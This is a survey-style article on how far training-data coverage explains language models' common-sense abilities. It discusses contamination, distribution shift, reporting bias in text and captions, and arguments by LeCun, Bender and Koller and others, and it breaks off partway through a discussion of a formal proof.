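# Training-data coverage and common-sense reasoning in language models

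## What does it mean for training data to cover a task?

A large language model produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, and it can then answer many everyday questions, such as whether a glass will break on a stone floor or why a guest who keeps checking her watch may want to leave. The training text may have contained the answer, or thousands of similar questions with their answers, or the model may have worked the answer out from other things it had learned. Training-data coverage is the extent to which the data contains a test question, close variants of it, or the separate facts and skills needed to answer it. Much of the debate over common sense in language models is about how far coverage explains their success.

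### Where a model's data comes from

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make it better at predicting each next token. In post-training, they use examples, human ratings or automatically checked answers to shape how the model responds and reasons.

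*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole training process for six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. Four of the models share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, made up of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. For the largest model, the team added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, then trained separate copies in five domains. In each domain, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies and finally trained the merged model on demonstrations.

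About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, generated by the team's software. Coverage can therefore extend beyond what people have written. For example, a developer who wants a model to reason about mugs and trays can generate a million stories about them.

Developers know which sources and filters they used, but they rarely know everything the resulting corpus contains. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than a hundred thousand years to read 22 trillion tokens, so the only way to find out what a corpus contains is to search it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora. About half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates, and several corpora contained items from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known common-sense test. Researchers call this overlap between training data and test data contamination.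 *Dolma* (2024), which describes another corpus, reports that it contained entire test datasets, including the Winograd Schema Challenge.

Outsiders usually know less still. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. Three met the criterion for reporting which subject areas the data came from, and none met the one for overlap between training data and tests. (The criteria were strict: a developer who reported overlap for a few selected tests got no credit.)

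### What counts as common sense

John McCarthy raised the problem of common sense in AI in 1959. *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* (Marcus and Davis) describes common sense as reasoning about things that are obvious to people but hard to specify for a machine. Researchers use "common-sense knowledge" to mean what nearly all people know about everyday objects, places, events and other people, but seldom state. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples: a car is heavier than an apple (physical), a person will feel happy after receiving gifts (social), and cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake (temporal).

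Common-sense knowledge needs to be distinguished carefully from other knowledge, because facts that people look up have been written down somewhere. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) distinguishes the two by whether a fact concerns a general concept, whether most people know it, and whether it lies outside any specialist field. By these criteria, the fact that houses have rooms is common sense, but the fact that the Palace of Versailles has 700 rooms is not.

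Test designers have often ignored the border between common sense and reference knowledge. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled samples from two popular tests and judged that about 27% of the items in CommonsenseQA, and about 56% in its successor, required encyclopedic or other reference knowledge. One of these questions is whether a male seahorse can give birth. They found that the most useful signs of common-sense knowledge were that a person could learn it from their own experience and that it was only a matter of shared belief. A high score on questions like the seahorse one shows only that a model absorbed something from books.

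Reasoning skill is distinct from common-sense knowledge. Someone who knows that a mug stays on a level tray can still lose track of the mug at the seventh of nine room changes, without having any gap in their common sense. A wrong answer on a test does not by itself show whether the knowledge or the skill was missing.

### Three degrees of coverage

A small child can answer the following question. Ana puts a mug on a tray in the kitchen and carries the tray into the bedroom. Where is the mug?

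Coverage is exact when the question and its answer appear in the training data, perhaps on a web page of puzzles for testing chatbots. A model can then reproduce the answer, so a correct answer is no evidence that it can reason about trays.

Under near coverage, the training data doesn't contain the exact question but does contain close variants of it. In one text, a porter wheels a book on a trolley into an office. In another, someone takes a basket upstairs with a cat asleep in it. Both texts include where the book or the cat ended up, so a model can answer the new question by swapping the nouns. This ability is useful, but it works only when the variant matches the question in the details that determine the answer. If Ana lifts the mug off the tray before she leaves the kitchen, the story still closely resembles the porter's, but an answer based on that resemblance is wrong.

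Component coverage is weaker. The data contains no story with this structure, only the pieces, scattered across unrelated documents: a tray is flat and holds things up, an object at rest on a support moves when the support moves, and whatever a person is carrying is in the same room as the person. The skill of chaining facts together may appear only in other subjects, such as geometry proofs or railway timetables. The model has to combine the pieces itself. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relates its own similar notion, "module coverage", to earlier ones in research on new combinations, such as compositional support and sufficient data diversity.

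Nobody has a measure for what counts as a close variant in ordinary prose, but *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact one for small artificial tasks. Two fragments of input are functionally equivalent if the data contains at least *k* contexts in which both occur, and swapping one for the other never changes the output in any of them. Coverage is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example through a chain of such swaps. For example, if "mug" and "bowl" lead to the same room in *k* different stories, a new story about a bowl is covered as soon as the data has the same story about a mug.

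The number *k* measures the strength of the evidence, and a program can compute the whole set before anyone trains a model. The definition is stricter than component coverage because an input can consist entirely of familiar steps and still not be reachable by any safe swap. It also requires fixed-length inputs with one correct output each, so it can't be applied to web data.

All of this concerns the data. Memorisation concerns the model: it means producing an answer from stored training examples and not from a rule that would also handle new cases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the contrast precise with description lengths. Let *L(D)* be the length of a plain listing of the data, *L(H)* the length of a rule, and *L(D | H)* the length of whatever remains to be specified once the rule is given. The rule has captured something only if

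*L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)*.

Storing a thousand stories about trays one by one takes far more space than storing the rule that things on a tray go where the tray goes, plus a short list of accidents where they don't. Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case of no compression, and adds that compression alone is not enough, because a rule may fit a quirk of one dataset.

Exact coverage makes memorisation possible but doesn't prove that it happened. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment in which neural networks learned completely random labels without error, which they could only have done by memorising them. The same kind of network generalised well from real labels. Evidently, we can't predict much about how a network will handle data with a pattern just from knowing that it can memorise.

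### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe the gap between training and test in another way. Write *x* for an input, *y* for the output, and *P(x, y)* for how often the pair occurs. A distribution shift exists when

*P*<sub>train</sub>*(x, y) ≠ P*<sub>test</sub>*(x, y)*.

Because *P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)*, the difference can lie in either factor. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, label shift when the same input calls for a different answer, and full shift when both factors change. "It doesn't run" is an example of label shift, since it is negative in a review of software but positive in a review of mascara. Common-sense tests mostly involve covariate shift, because web authors may write about mugs more or less often, but the correct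 answer to where the mug ends up is still the bedroom.

"Out-of-distribution" therefore means little unless we say how the test differs from the training data. The input may be new, as when the tray carries an object whose name never occurs in the data. The combination may be new, as when trays, trolleys and lifts are each familiar but no text describes a tray on a trolley in a lift. The test may be longer than anything in training, with twelve moves when the training stories have at most three. Or only the format may differ, with the same story given as a table of times and places. If a model succeeds on the prose but fails on the table, its problem is with the format. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates task, length and format in this way, and grades the tasks from entirely familiar, through new combinations of familiar operations,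 to entirely new.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. They measure the discrepancy Δ between training and test as the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any one set of cases, so that Δ runs from 0 to 1. If the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) never exceeds *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

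The right-hand side of the inequality is only an upper bound on the loss. Once Δ reaches one half, this bound is at least *B*, which the loss cannot exceed anyway, so the inequality rules nothing out. Δ also counts differences that are irrelevant to the task. For example, adding one meaningless word that never occurs in training to every test question raises Δ to 1. The theorem therefore shows that the loss is limited when the test questions are close to the training data, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model does worse when they are far from it.

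Researchers also cannot always check what the training data contains. Hupkes and colleagues needed a category of "assumed" shift, partly for studies in which researchers had no access to the training data and so could not confirm that the test differed from it. Most tests of closed commercial models fall into this category.

### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test of novelty

In an older vocabulary, a prediction is interpolation if it falls between the training examples and extrapolation if it falls beyond them. Critics often say that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies the geometric definition literally, treating each example as a point with *d* coordinates. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two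 dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A test point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

They then applied a 1988 theorem about *N* points drawn evenly from a ball. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to 1 if *N* is greater than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and to 0 if it is smaller. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The largest K2-Horizon model represents each token with 6,144 numbers, and for that many dimensions the threshold has more than 900 digits. The threshold grows so fast because a point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that test points fall outside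 the hull even without distribution shift, when they come from the same source as the training points.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to represent each image as 512 numbers, then picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of test images in each of three collections fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet photographs, and zero for the small pictures of CIFAR. Image networks still classify such pictures well, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes a case hard.

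In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected that these were the wrong dimensions. Small image classifiers with 128 units in their last hidden layer lost almost no accuracy when that layer was reduced to eight dimensions, or even four, and the great majority of test images lay inside the hull in the reduced space. Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating therefore depends on the space used to describe the data. Freeborn thinks each side is probably right by its own definition.

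Whether a failure counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how the inputs are represented. Freeborn takes an example from Gary Marcus, in which a small network learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed to interpolate. In binary, however, every training example ends in 0, so 7 lies outside the hull and the failure is one of extrapolation. Sentences are harder to classify than numbers because they have no coordinates until a model assigns them. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example predicted success better than hull membership did. That result comes from image classifiers, but it leads back to the question of how close the training data is to the test, and in what respect.

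### The strong and weak coverage theses

The strong coverage thesis is that a model can succeed at a task only if its training data covers that task. The weak thesis is that success becomes more likely as coverage increases. People switch between the two, but the evidence needed to support or refute them differs.

The strong thesis must specify which degree of coverage it means. For exact coverage it is false, since models can answer newly written questions. For component coverage it is nearly impossible to refute, because 22 trillion tokens leave out few ordinary skills and few ordinary facts, apart from the obvious ones people tend not to write down (reporting bias). It makes a substantive claim about near coverage, predicting that accuracy drops sharply to the level of guessing where close variants run out, even though every component is in the data. The drop should come at the same place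 in a larger model, but a few added examples of the right kind should move it. Zhao and colleagues come close to this position when they hypothesise that success depends fundamentally on the discrepancy between training and test, and not on a model's architecture or scale. Chang and colleagues are more careful, drawing a hard boundary for pattern matching only and naming two other mechanisms by which a model might generalise.

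Repeated success beyond near coverage would refute the strong thesis, but only if someone can show that the variants were absent from the training data. If the corpus is closed, a defender of the thesis can always suppose that it contains them. Failures need the same scrutiny. If a model fails on a new combination that is also longer and oddly formatted, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

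The weak thesis predicts that accuracy rises with the number of close variants in the training data, though it may stay well above guessing where there are none. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the size of *k* matters, and the edge of the covered set may have no special importance. A model that only matched patterns would show this rise, but so might one that reasons, just as people are quicker at the sums they practise. Evidence for the weak thesis therefore does little to establish the strong one. Equal accuracy on common and rare questions of equal difficulty would count against the weak thesis. Matching questions for difficulty is hard, though, because the things people write about most may also be the simplest. Accuracy would then rise with frequency even if coverage contributed nothing.

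## Is common-sense knowledge missing from text?

A model can combine everyday facts only if its training data supplies them in some form. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because reporting bias leads text to mention unusual things too often and obvious things too rarely.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that how often text mentions something can differ greatly from how often it occurs in the world. Programs that gathered general knowledge from text commonly treated a claim as more reliable the more often it appeared. Gordon and Van Durme checked that assumption against Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time".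 A person's eyes are mentioned 18 million times and a person's spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both.

The count for "murdered" is a little inflated because the word is also used as an adjective ("the murdered man"), while "breathed" hardly ever is. But everyone breathes thousands of times a day, so correcting for this would not make the phrase counts a reliable guide to how often these events happen.

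Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for the bias. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who says "I paid for the book" doesn't add that they then owned it. The other reason is that people talk about what interests their listeners. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Lin and Parikh (2015), in *Don't Just Listen, Use Your Imagination*, add that some common sense is awkward to put into words.

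### Actions and outcomes

A program that only counts phrases directly inherits reporting bias. A language model might do better because it pools evidence from many contexts. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested this by repeating the earlier experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three leading models of the time.

For actions, Shwartz and Choi gave each model openings such as "The person is" and recorded its score for each verb as the next word. They then compared these scores with statistics on how often Americans do each thing in a lifetime, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and increases as they differ more. The divergence was 2.94 for raw phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from reality than the counts were. The models gave better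 estimates than the counts for blinking and eating but worse ones for breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text does. Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT's figure for dying reflects its training on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

Shwartz and Choi tested models' knowledge of outcomes with COPA, which describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. Always picking the more common answer position gets 55% right. The best model, the largest GPT-2, got 61%. They also had models continue a story about a man who turns on a faucet. Some continuations described water running in a steady stream, and one described the man's blood spraying everywhere.

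In the action test, a high score for dying is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned that people breathe all day. Developers train these models to predict text, so if writers often follow "The person is" with "dead", a perfect model of text should do the same, whatever else it has learned about people. Testing whether a model has learned about breathing requires asking about the world in a way that the model can't treat as a request for typical prose.

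Shwartz and Choi's test of properties has a related problem. They hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and asked models to restore them. The larger BERT model got 56% right, and 70% after further training on over a million such sentences. But an answer counted as correct only if it matched the original word, whether or not that was the object's usual colour. In the training sentences, the most common colour for a banana was green.

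### The colour of a banana

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) avoided this by asking crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They discarded the ratings of anyone who rated spinach less than half green. They then sorted the objects into those with a single typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can be any colour (shirts).

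Google's count of phrases in books shows the bias. "Green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour word directly before the name of a single-colour object about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that can be any colour. Paik and colleagues then tested fourteen text-only versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models' rankings of colours correlated at about 63 with the phrase counts and only 40 to 43 with the human ratings.

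Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model. Their evidence was that the models' answers matched the books more closely than they matched people's ratings, and that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, did better. Because CLIP can't fill in blanks, they trained a small network to predict colours from each model's internal representations. CLIP scored 64 and the best text-only model 55. They also reported that the models did worst on single-colour objects, where the bias should have the most effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average correlation with human ratings was 40 for those objects and 43 for the any-colour ones, while individual objects varied by more than 20 points around each average.

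The largest text-only model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same 521 objects. Each model completed a sentence of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color", sometimes after being shown five solved examples. The table gives the share of objects for which the top answer was right, and the correlations of the models' answers with people's answers and with phrase counts.

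| Source of the answer | Right, all objects | Right, single-colour objects | Correlation with people | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts alone | 36% | 44% | 44 | 100 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters, five examples | 44% | 53% | 53 | 62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion, five examples | 58% | 73% | 62 | 61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion, five examples | 65% | 81% | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, five examples | 63% | 82% | 62 | 56 |
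| PaLM, 540 billion, no examples | 43% | 53% | 46 | 66 |

When given examples, the larger models agreed more with human judgement and slightly less with the phrase counts. The biggest gains came on objects whose colour people rarely mention, which is strong evidence that text-only models need not repeat the bias.

The last row of the table makes the results harder to interpret. Without examples, the largest PaLM model still tracked the phrase counts much more closely than it tracked people. Five examples can hardly have taught it the colours of hundreds of other objects, so it had presumably learned most of them already, and the examples showed it which sort of answer to give. Small models may also have had some knowledge that their answers didn't show, although five examples helped them much less.

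The results also don't show how the large models learned the colours. The phrase counts cover only colour words directly in front of an object, so they include "yellow banana" but not "the banana had turned yellow". Liu and colleagues point out that typical colours may appear in longer passages, and that a larger model may simply remember more of those passages. In that case, scale would have improved the model's memory for facts that people had written down.

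Colour is also an easy case. There are eleven possible answers, all common words, and each object requires only one association. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) adds that colours combine with objects in a regular way: black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common. A model can also learn that bananas are yellow without combining facts, which it would have to do to track a mug through several rooms.

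### Books for small children

If writers leave out what their readers already know, books for young children should leave out less. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) tests this by looking for 4,245 basic properties of everyday things, such as that alligators are green, in 496 books for children aged one to six. The books stated these properties about three times as often per sentence as C4, a large collection of ordinary web text, and five times as often per word. Books for readers aged twelve to fourteen stated them barely more often than web text, which suggests that writers stop explaining the obvious by the time readers reach that age.

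The researchers then trained a BERT model further on the small children's books and had it fill in blanks in common-sense sentences. On one set, about basic properties, its first guess was right 10.6% of the time, up from 9.1%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on a second set and fell slightly on a third, which used stilted sentences made from templates. Further training on ordinary web text lowered the score on the first set, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain from the children's books. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model directly on a database of common-sense facts, and training it on the children's books first made almost no difference.

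These effects are small, but the books amounted to only two megabytes of text. The books also introduced their own bias. Before the extra training, BERT's predictions for what bears do were mostly fragments of words. Afterwards they included eating, walking and sleeping, but also singing and dancing.

### Captions on the web

Reruns of the action and colour tests on 2026 models are hard to find. The closest recent work finds reporting bias in image captions too, where researchers can compare the text with the image. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports that in LAION, a public collection with 2.33 billion English captions, the most common colour word before "banana" is "green", and the most common before "swan" is "black".

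Kamath and colleagues looked for four other kinds of information that people tend to omit from captions unless they have a reason to include them. They searched for keywords such as "left of" and then checked samples by hand, because keywords can also match phrases that aren't spatial, such as "right of way". They estimated that 0.1% of LAION captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%.

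The researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained only on LAION, that varied in model size and amount of training data. Scaling up did not improve accuracy on spatial or temporal questions, and it improved accuracy very slightly on negation and slowly on counting. On spatial questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, models of five different sizes scored between 26% and 31%, and the smallest did best. By 2024, some models with undisclosed training data had scored above 97% on the same questions, so the limit applies to this kind of model trained on these captions. The paper's title could be misread as describing a limit on models in general.

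The most telling evidence comes from an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the general instructions of an older dataset, 2% of captions included a negation and 2% a relation in time. When the researchers asked for both, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. People can evidently describe these things, but leave them out because nobody asks. The same applies to synthetic data. Captions that GPT-4 wrote for one training set rarely mentioned time. Its instructions did ask for counts and positions, but many of those it gave were wrong. Generating more text therefore fills a gap only if the developer knows to ask for what is missing and the generating model gets it right.

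Images might supply what text leaves out, as CLIP's success with colours suggests, but so far the benefit looks uneven. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,400 questions about the senses, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models, scoring 69% compared with 86% for people. Across four pairs, image-reading models scored an average of only 2.3 points higher than the text-only models they were built on. However, many of the visual questions involve mentally rotating or folding shapes, so wrong answers may reflect poor reasoning rather than facts missing from the text.

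### Rarely written, never written, or not even implied

Arguments about reporting bias often conflate three claims: that people rarely write a fact down, that nobody ever writes it down, and that nothing in text even implies it. The studies of murder, bananas and captions all support the first claim. But they measure shares, and a tiny share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. The 0.1% of LAION captions with a spatial relation number more than two million. C4 is about 150,000 times the size of the collection of small children's books, so even if plain statements of common sense are a fifth as frequent in C4, it should contain about 30,000 times as many of them.

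There is much less evidence that some facts are never written down. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that some basic knowledge goes unstated, for example that a solid object can't be in two places at once and that people can't walk through walls. They gave these as examples but didn't search for them. Both facts appear in philosophy lectures and the rules of many games, and now in their own paper. Nobody has written about every mug on every tray, but reasoning about a particular mug means applying general knowledge to a new case, which would be necessary even if every general fact were written down.

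The strongest claim is that nothing in text implies the missing facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has to assume this when he argues that no language model could learn from text what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Gordon and Van Durme supplied some of the best evidence against it as a general claim. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Schubert (2012) had earlier used such patterns to estimate how often people do everyday things. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

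A model must still be able to use the hints that text contains. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences like "but it didn't break" to the outcome test, accuracy mostly fell, because the models of 2020 gave too little weight to negation.

Omission can be informative in itself. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if speakers follow Grice's principles, a perfect model of their text contains enough information to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose we want to know whether sentence *x* entails sentence *y*. The test is roughly

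score = log *p*(*y* after *x*) − log *p*(*y* after *y*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the second sentence. Speakers who avoid redundancy almost never say the same thing twice, so the last term marks how unlikely a wholly redundant sentence is. If *y* is just as unlikely after *x*, the score is near zero, and *x* already implied *y*.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real models. The score separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with entailed sentences more likely to come next. In six collections of human-written text, including books, news and restaurant reviews, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the theory would allow at most a handful in every hundred thousand. So people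 state the obvious more often than Grice's maxim suggests, at least when it is obvious from what they have just said.

None of this proves that text implies every common-sense fact. But showing that text doesn't imply a particular fact would require ruling out every indirect way to infer it. A model's wrong answer can't do that, because the model may have learned the fact and failed to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) found that twelve models often overlooked everyday requirements of a task, even though they could state those requirements when asked directly.

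## Can a model work out what text leaves unsaid?

Nobody can list every way an unwritten fact might be inferred from written text. The debate over whether models can make these inferences has therefore relied on examples, thought experiments and proofs about simplified languages, and more recently on experiments with models.

### The object on the pushed table

The best-known example comes from a 2022 interview with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object sitting on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it. He said that even a "GPT 5000" would not.

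The premise is false if taken literally. Introductory physics textbooks routinely explain that friction carries a crate along on the back of an accelerating truck unless the truck accelerates too sharply. LeCun could fairly reply that a small child knows about the table without having heard of friction, and that hardly anyone writes down the child's version. The interesting question is whether a model could infer the case nobody described from the texts that do exist.

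In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun argue that every way of representing information keeps some things and drops others. Sentences are good at conveying separate objects, their properties and their relations, but bad at conveying irregular shapes, motion or the small adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Sentences also convey little on their own. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" could mean an ink pen or a playpen, and a reader who knows the sizes of boxes and pens can tell which. Browning and LeCun infer that text is useful to people because people already understand the world, and that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it trains.

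A puzzle usually has a few right answers and many wrong ones, so a model trained to predict the next words will do better if it learns to solve puzzles. Browning and LeCun also accept that this brings some genuine understanding. They think models lack know-how, and give the example of a model that can explain long division but can't do it. Current models can do long division by writing out the steps. Surfing is a better example, but a model that can't surf may still know where a phone goes when someone pushes the table it's on. The argument from know-how is therefore better evidence of a limit on physical skill than on common-sense knowledge.

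LeCun has also argued from the sheer quantity of data. In a later conversation, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared a text corpus with what a small child sees. He put the corpus at 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second:

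16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

By this estimate, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the corpus contains. (With the 22 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon corpus, the ratio falls to about 26.)

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of vision. This seems right. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes and learns very little from most of them, while "The glass fell off the table and broke" takes about 40 bytes. Children blind from birth are an even bigger problem for the comparison, because they get none of those 10<sup>15</sup> bytes but still learn that things on a table move with it. Counting bytes therefore can't establish LeCun's claim that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which he says could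 be a simulated one. He may still be right, since blind children can hear, touch things and push tables.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguished form, the marks or sounds that make up language, from meaning, the relation between those marks or sounds and what people use them to communicate. They argued that because a language model is trained only on form, it "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is trained on.

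"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and becomes good at predicting what each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages well enough with small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

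The octopus story involves two claims, one about meaning and one about behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what an expression standardly means in a language from what a particular speaker intends by it. If understanding the word "bear" requires some contact with bears, or with the intentions of people who talk about them, the octopus doesn't understand it, even if it gives excellent advice. Whether its advice would be bad is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what came through the cable. The octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training data includes hunting guides, woodworking manuals and many reports of bear attacks. Current chatbots give sensible answers about bears and sticks.

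Common-sense tests measure only behaviour. To say where the phone ends up, a model needs the right relations between phones, tables and pushing, and it could have those without ever encountering a phone. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it far from obvious that models of this kind could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

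### How indirect mentions could settle an unstated fact

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known argument that a model can work out what text leaves unsaid. He argues that people, events and physical processes produce text, so a model can predict text very well only by representing them. In his example, the next word on the last page of a detective novel is the murderer's name. A reader who has followed the clues has a much better chance of predicting it than one who knows only which names are common.

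This argument gives a reason to expect some understanding but doesn't guarantee it. The murderer's name is one word in a novel of perhaps a hundred thousand, and a model can predict most of the others from grammar and familiar phrases. Training rewards whatever improves prediction, including shortcuts that have nothing to do with the plot. Whether a model learns the deeper pattern depends on how often that pattern helps prediction and how hard it is to learn.

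The pushed table shows how this could work. Suppose a corpus never describes an object on a pushed table, but contains many sentences like these:

- She carried the tray upstairs and handed him his tea.
- The porter wheeled the cart to platform nine and unloaded the trunks.
- The ship reached Lisbon with forty barrels on deck.

Each of these sentences puts the tea, trunks or barrels where the tray, cart or ship went, without mentioning that they moved. If a model predicted that objects stay where they were, it would assign a low probability to someone unloading the trunks at platform nine. It could learn separate rules for tea on trays, trunks on carts and barrels on ships. But if it learned that things resting on a support go where the support goes, it would also predict sentences about stretchers, sledges and conveyor belts. This general rule becomes more useful as the corpus includes more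 kinds of support.

A table differs from a tray, however, because people seldom push a table to transport what is on it. The model may have learned only that objects move when someone deliberately takes them somewhere. Some sentences can rule this out, such as "He drove off with his wallet on the roof of the car" or "She shoved the desk against the wall, and the lamp on it hit the window." Others show where the support rule fails, such as "He whipped the tablecloth away and the plates stayed where they were."

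Each sentence may be only weak evidence, but weak evidence accumulates. Suppose that the support rule makes each relevant sentence 10% more probable than a rival rule does. After a hundred independent sentences, the odds in favour of the support rule have grown by a factor of

1.1<sup>100</sup> ≈ 14,000.

The sentences have to be independent, because a hundred copies of one sentence provide no more evidence than one. They also have to be more probable under one rule than under the other, because no amount of text can distinguish two rules that give the same probability to everything people write. This calculation describes an ideal reasoner, and a real model's training may never arrive at the rule that the text supports best.

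### A proof that assertions are not always enough

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system reads a huge amount of computer code without running it and then has to work out what programs do. Critics had pointed out that real code contains clues. Programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3" and usually expect them to pass, so a system that read enough of these checks could learn what assigning a value to *x* does. Ordinary language has similar clues. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" links two descriptions of one animal.

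To find out how much a learner could work out from such clues, Merrill and colleagues imagined one with a better source of information than any corpus. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the correct answer. It must use the answers to build a representation of each expression, and then use those representations, without further queries, to determine whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

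Their first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed in languages where each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and stores the position of the first match. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same stored position.

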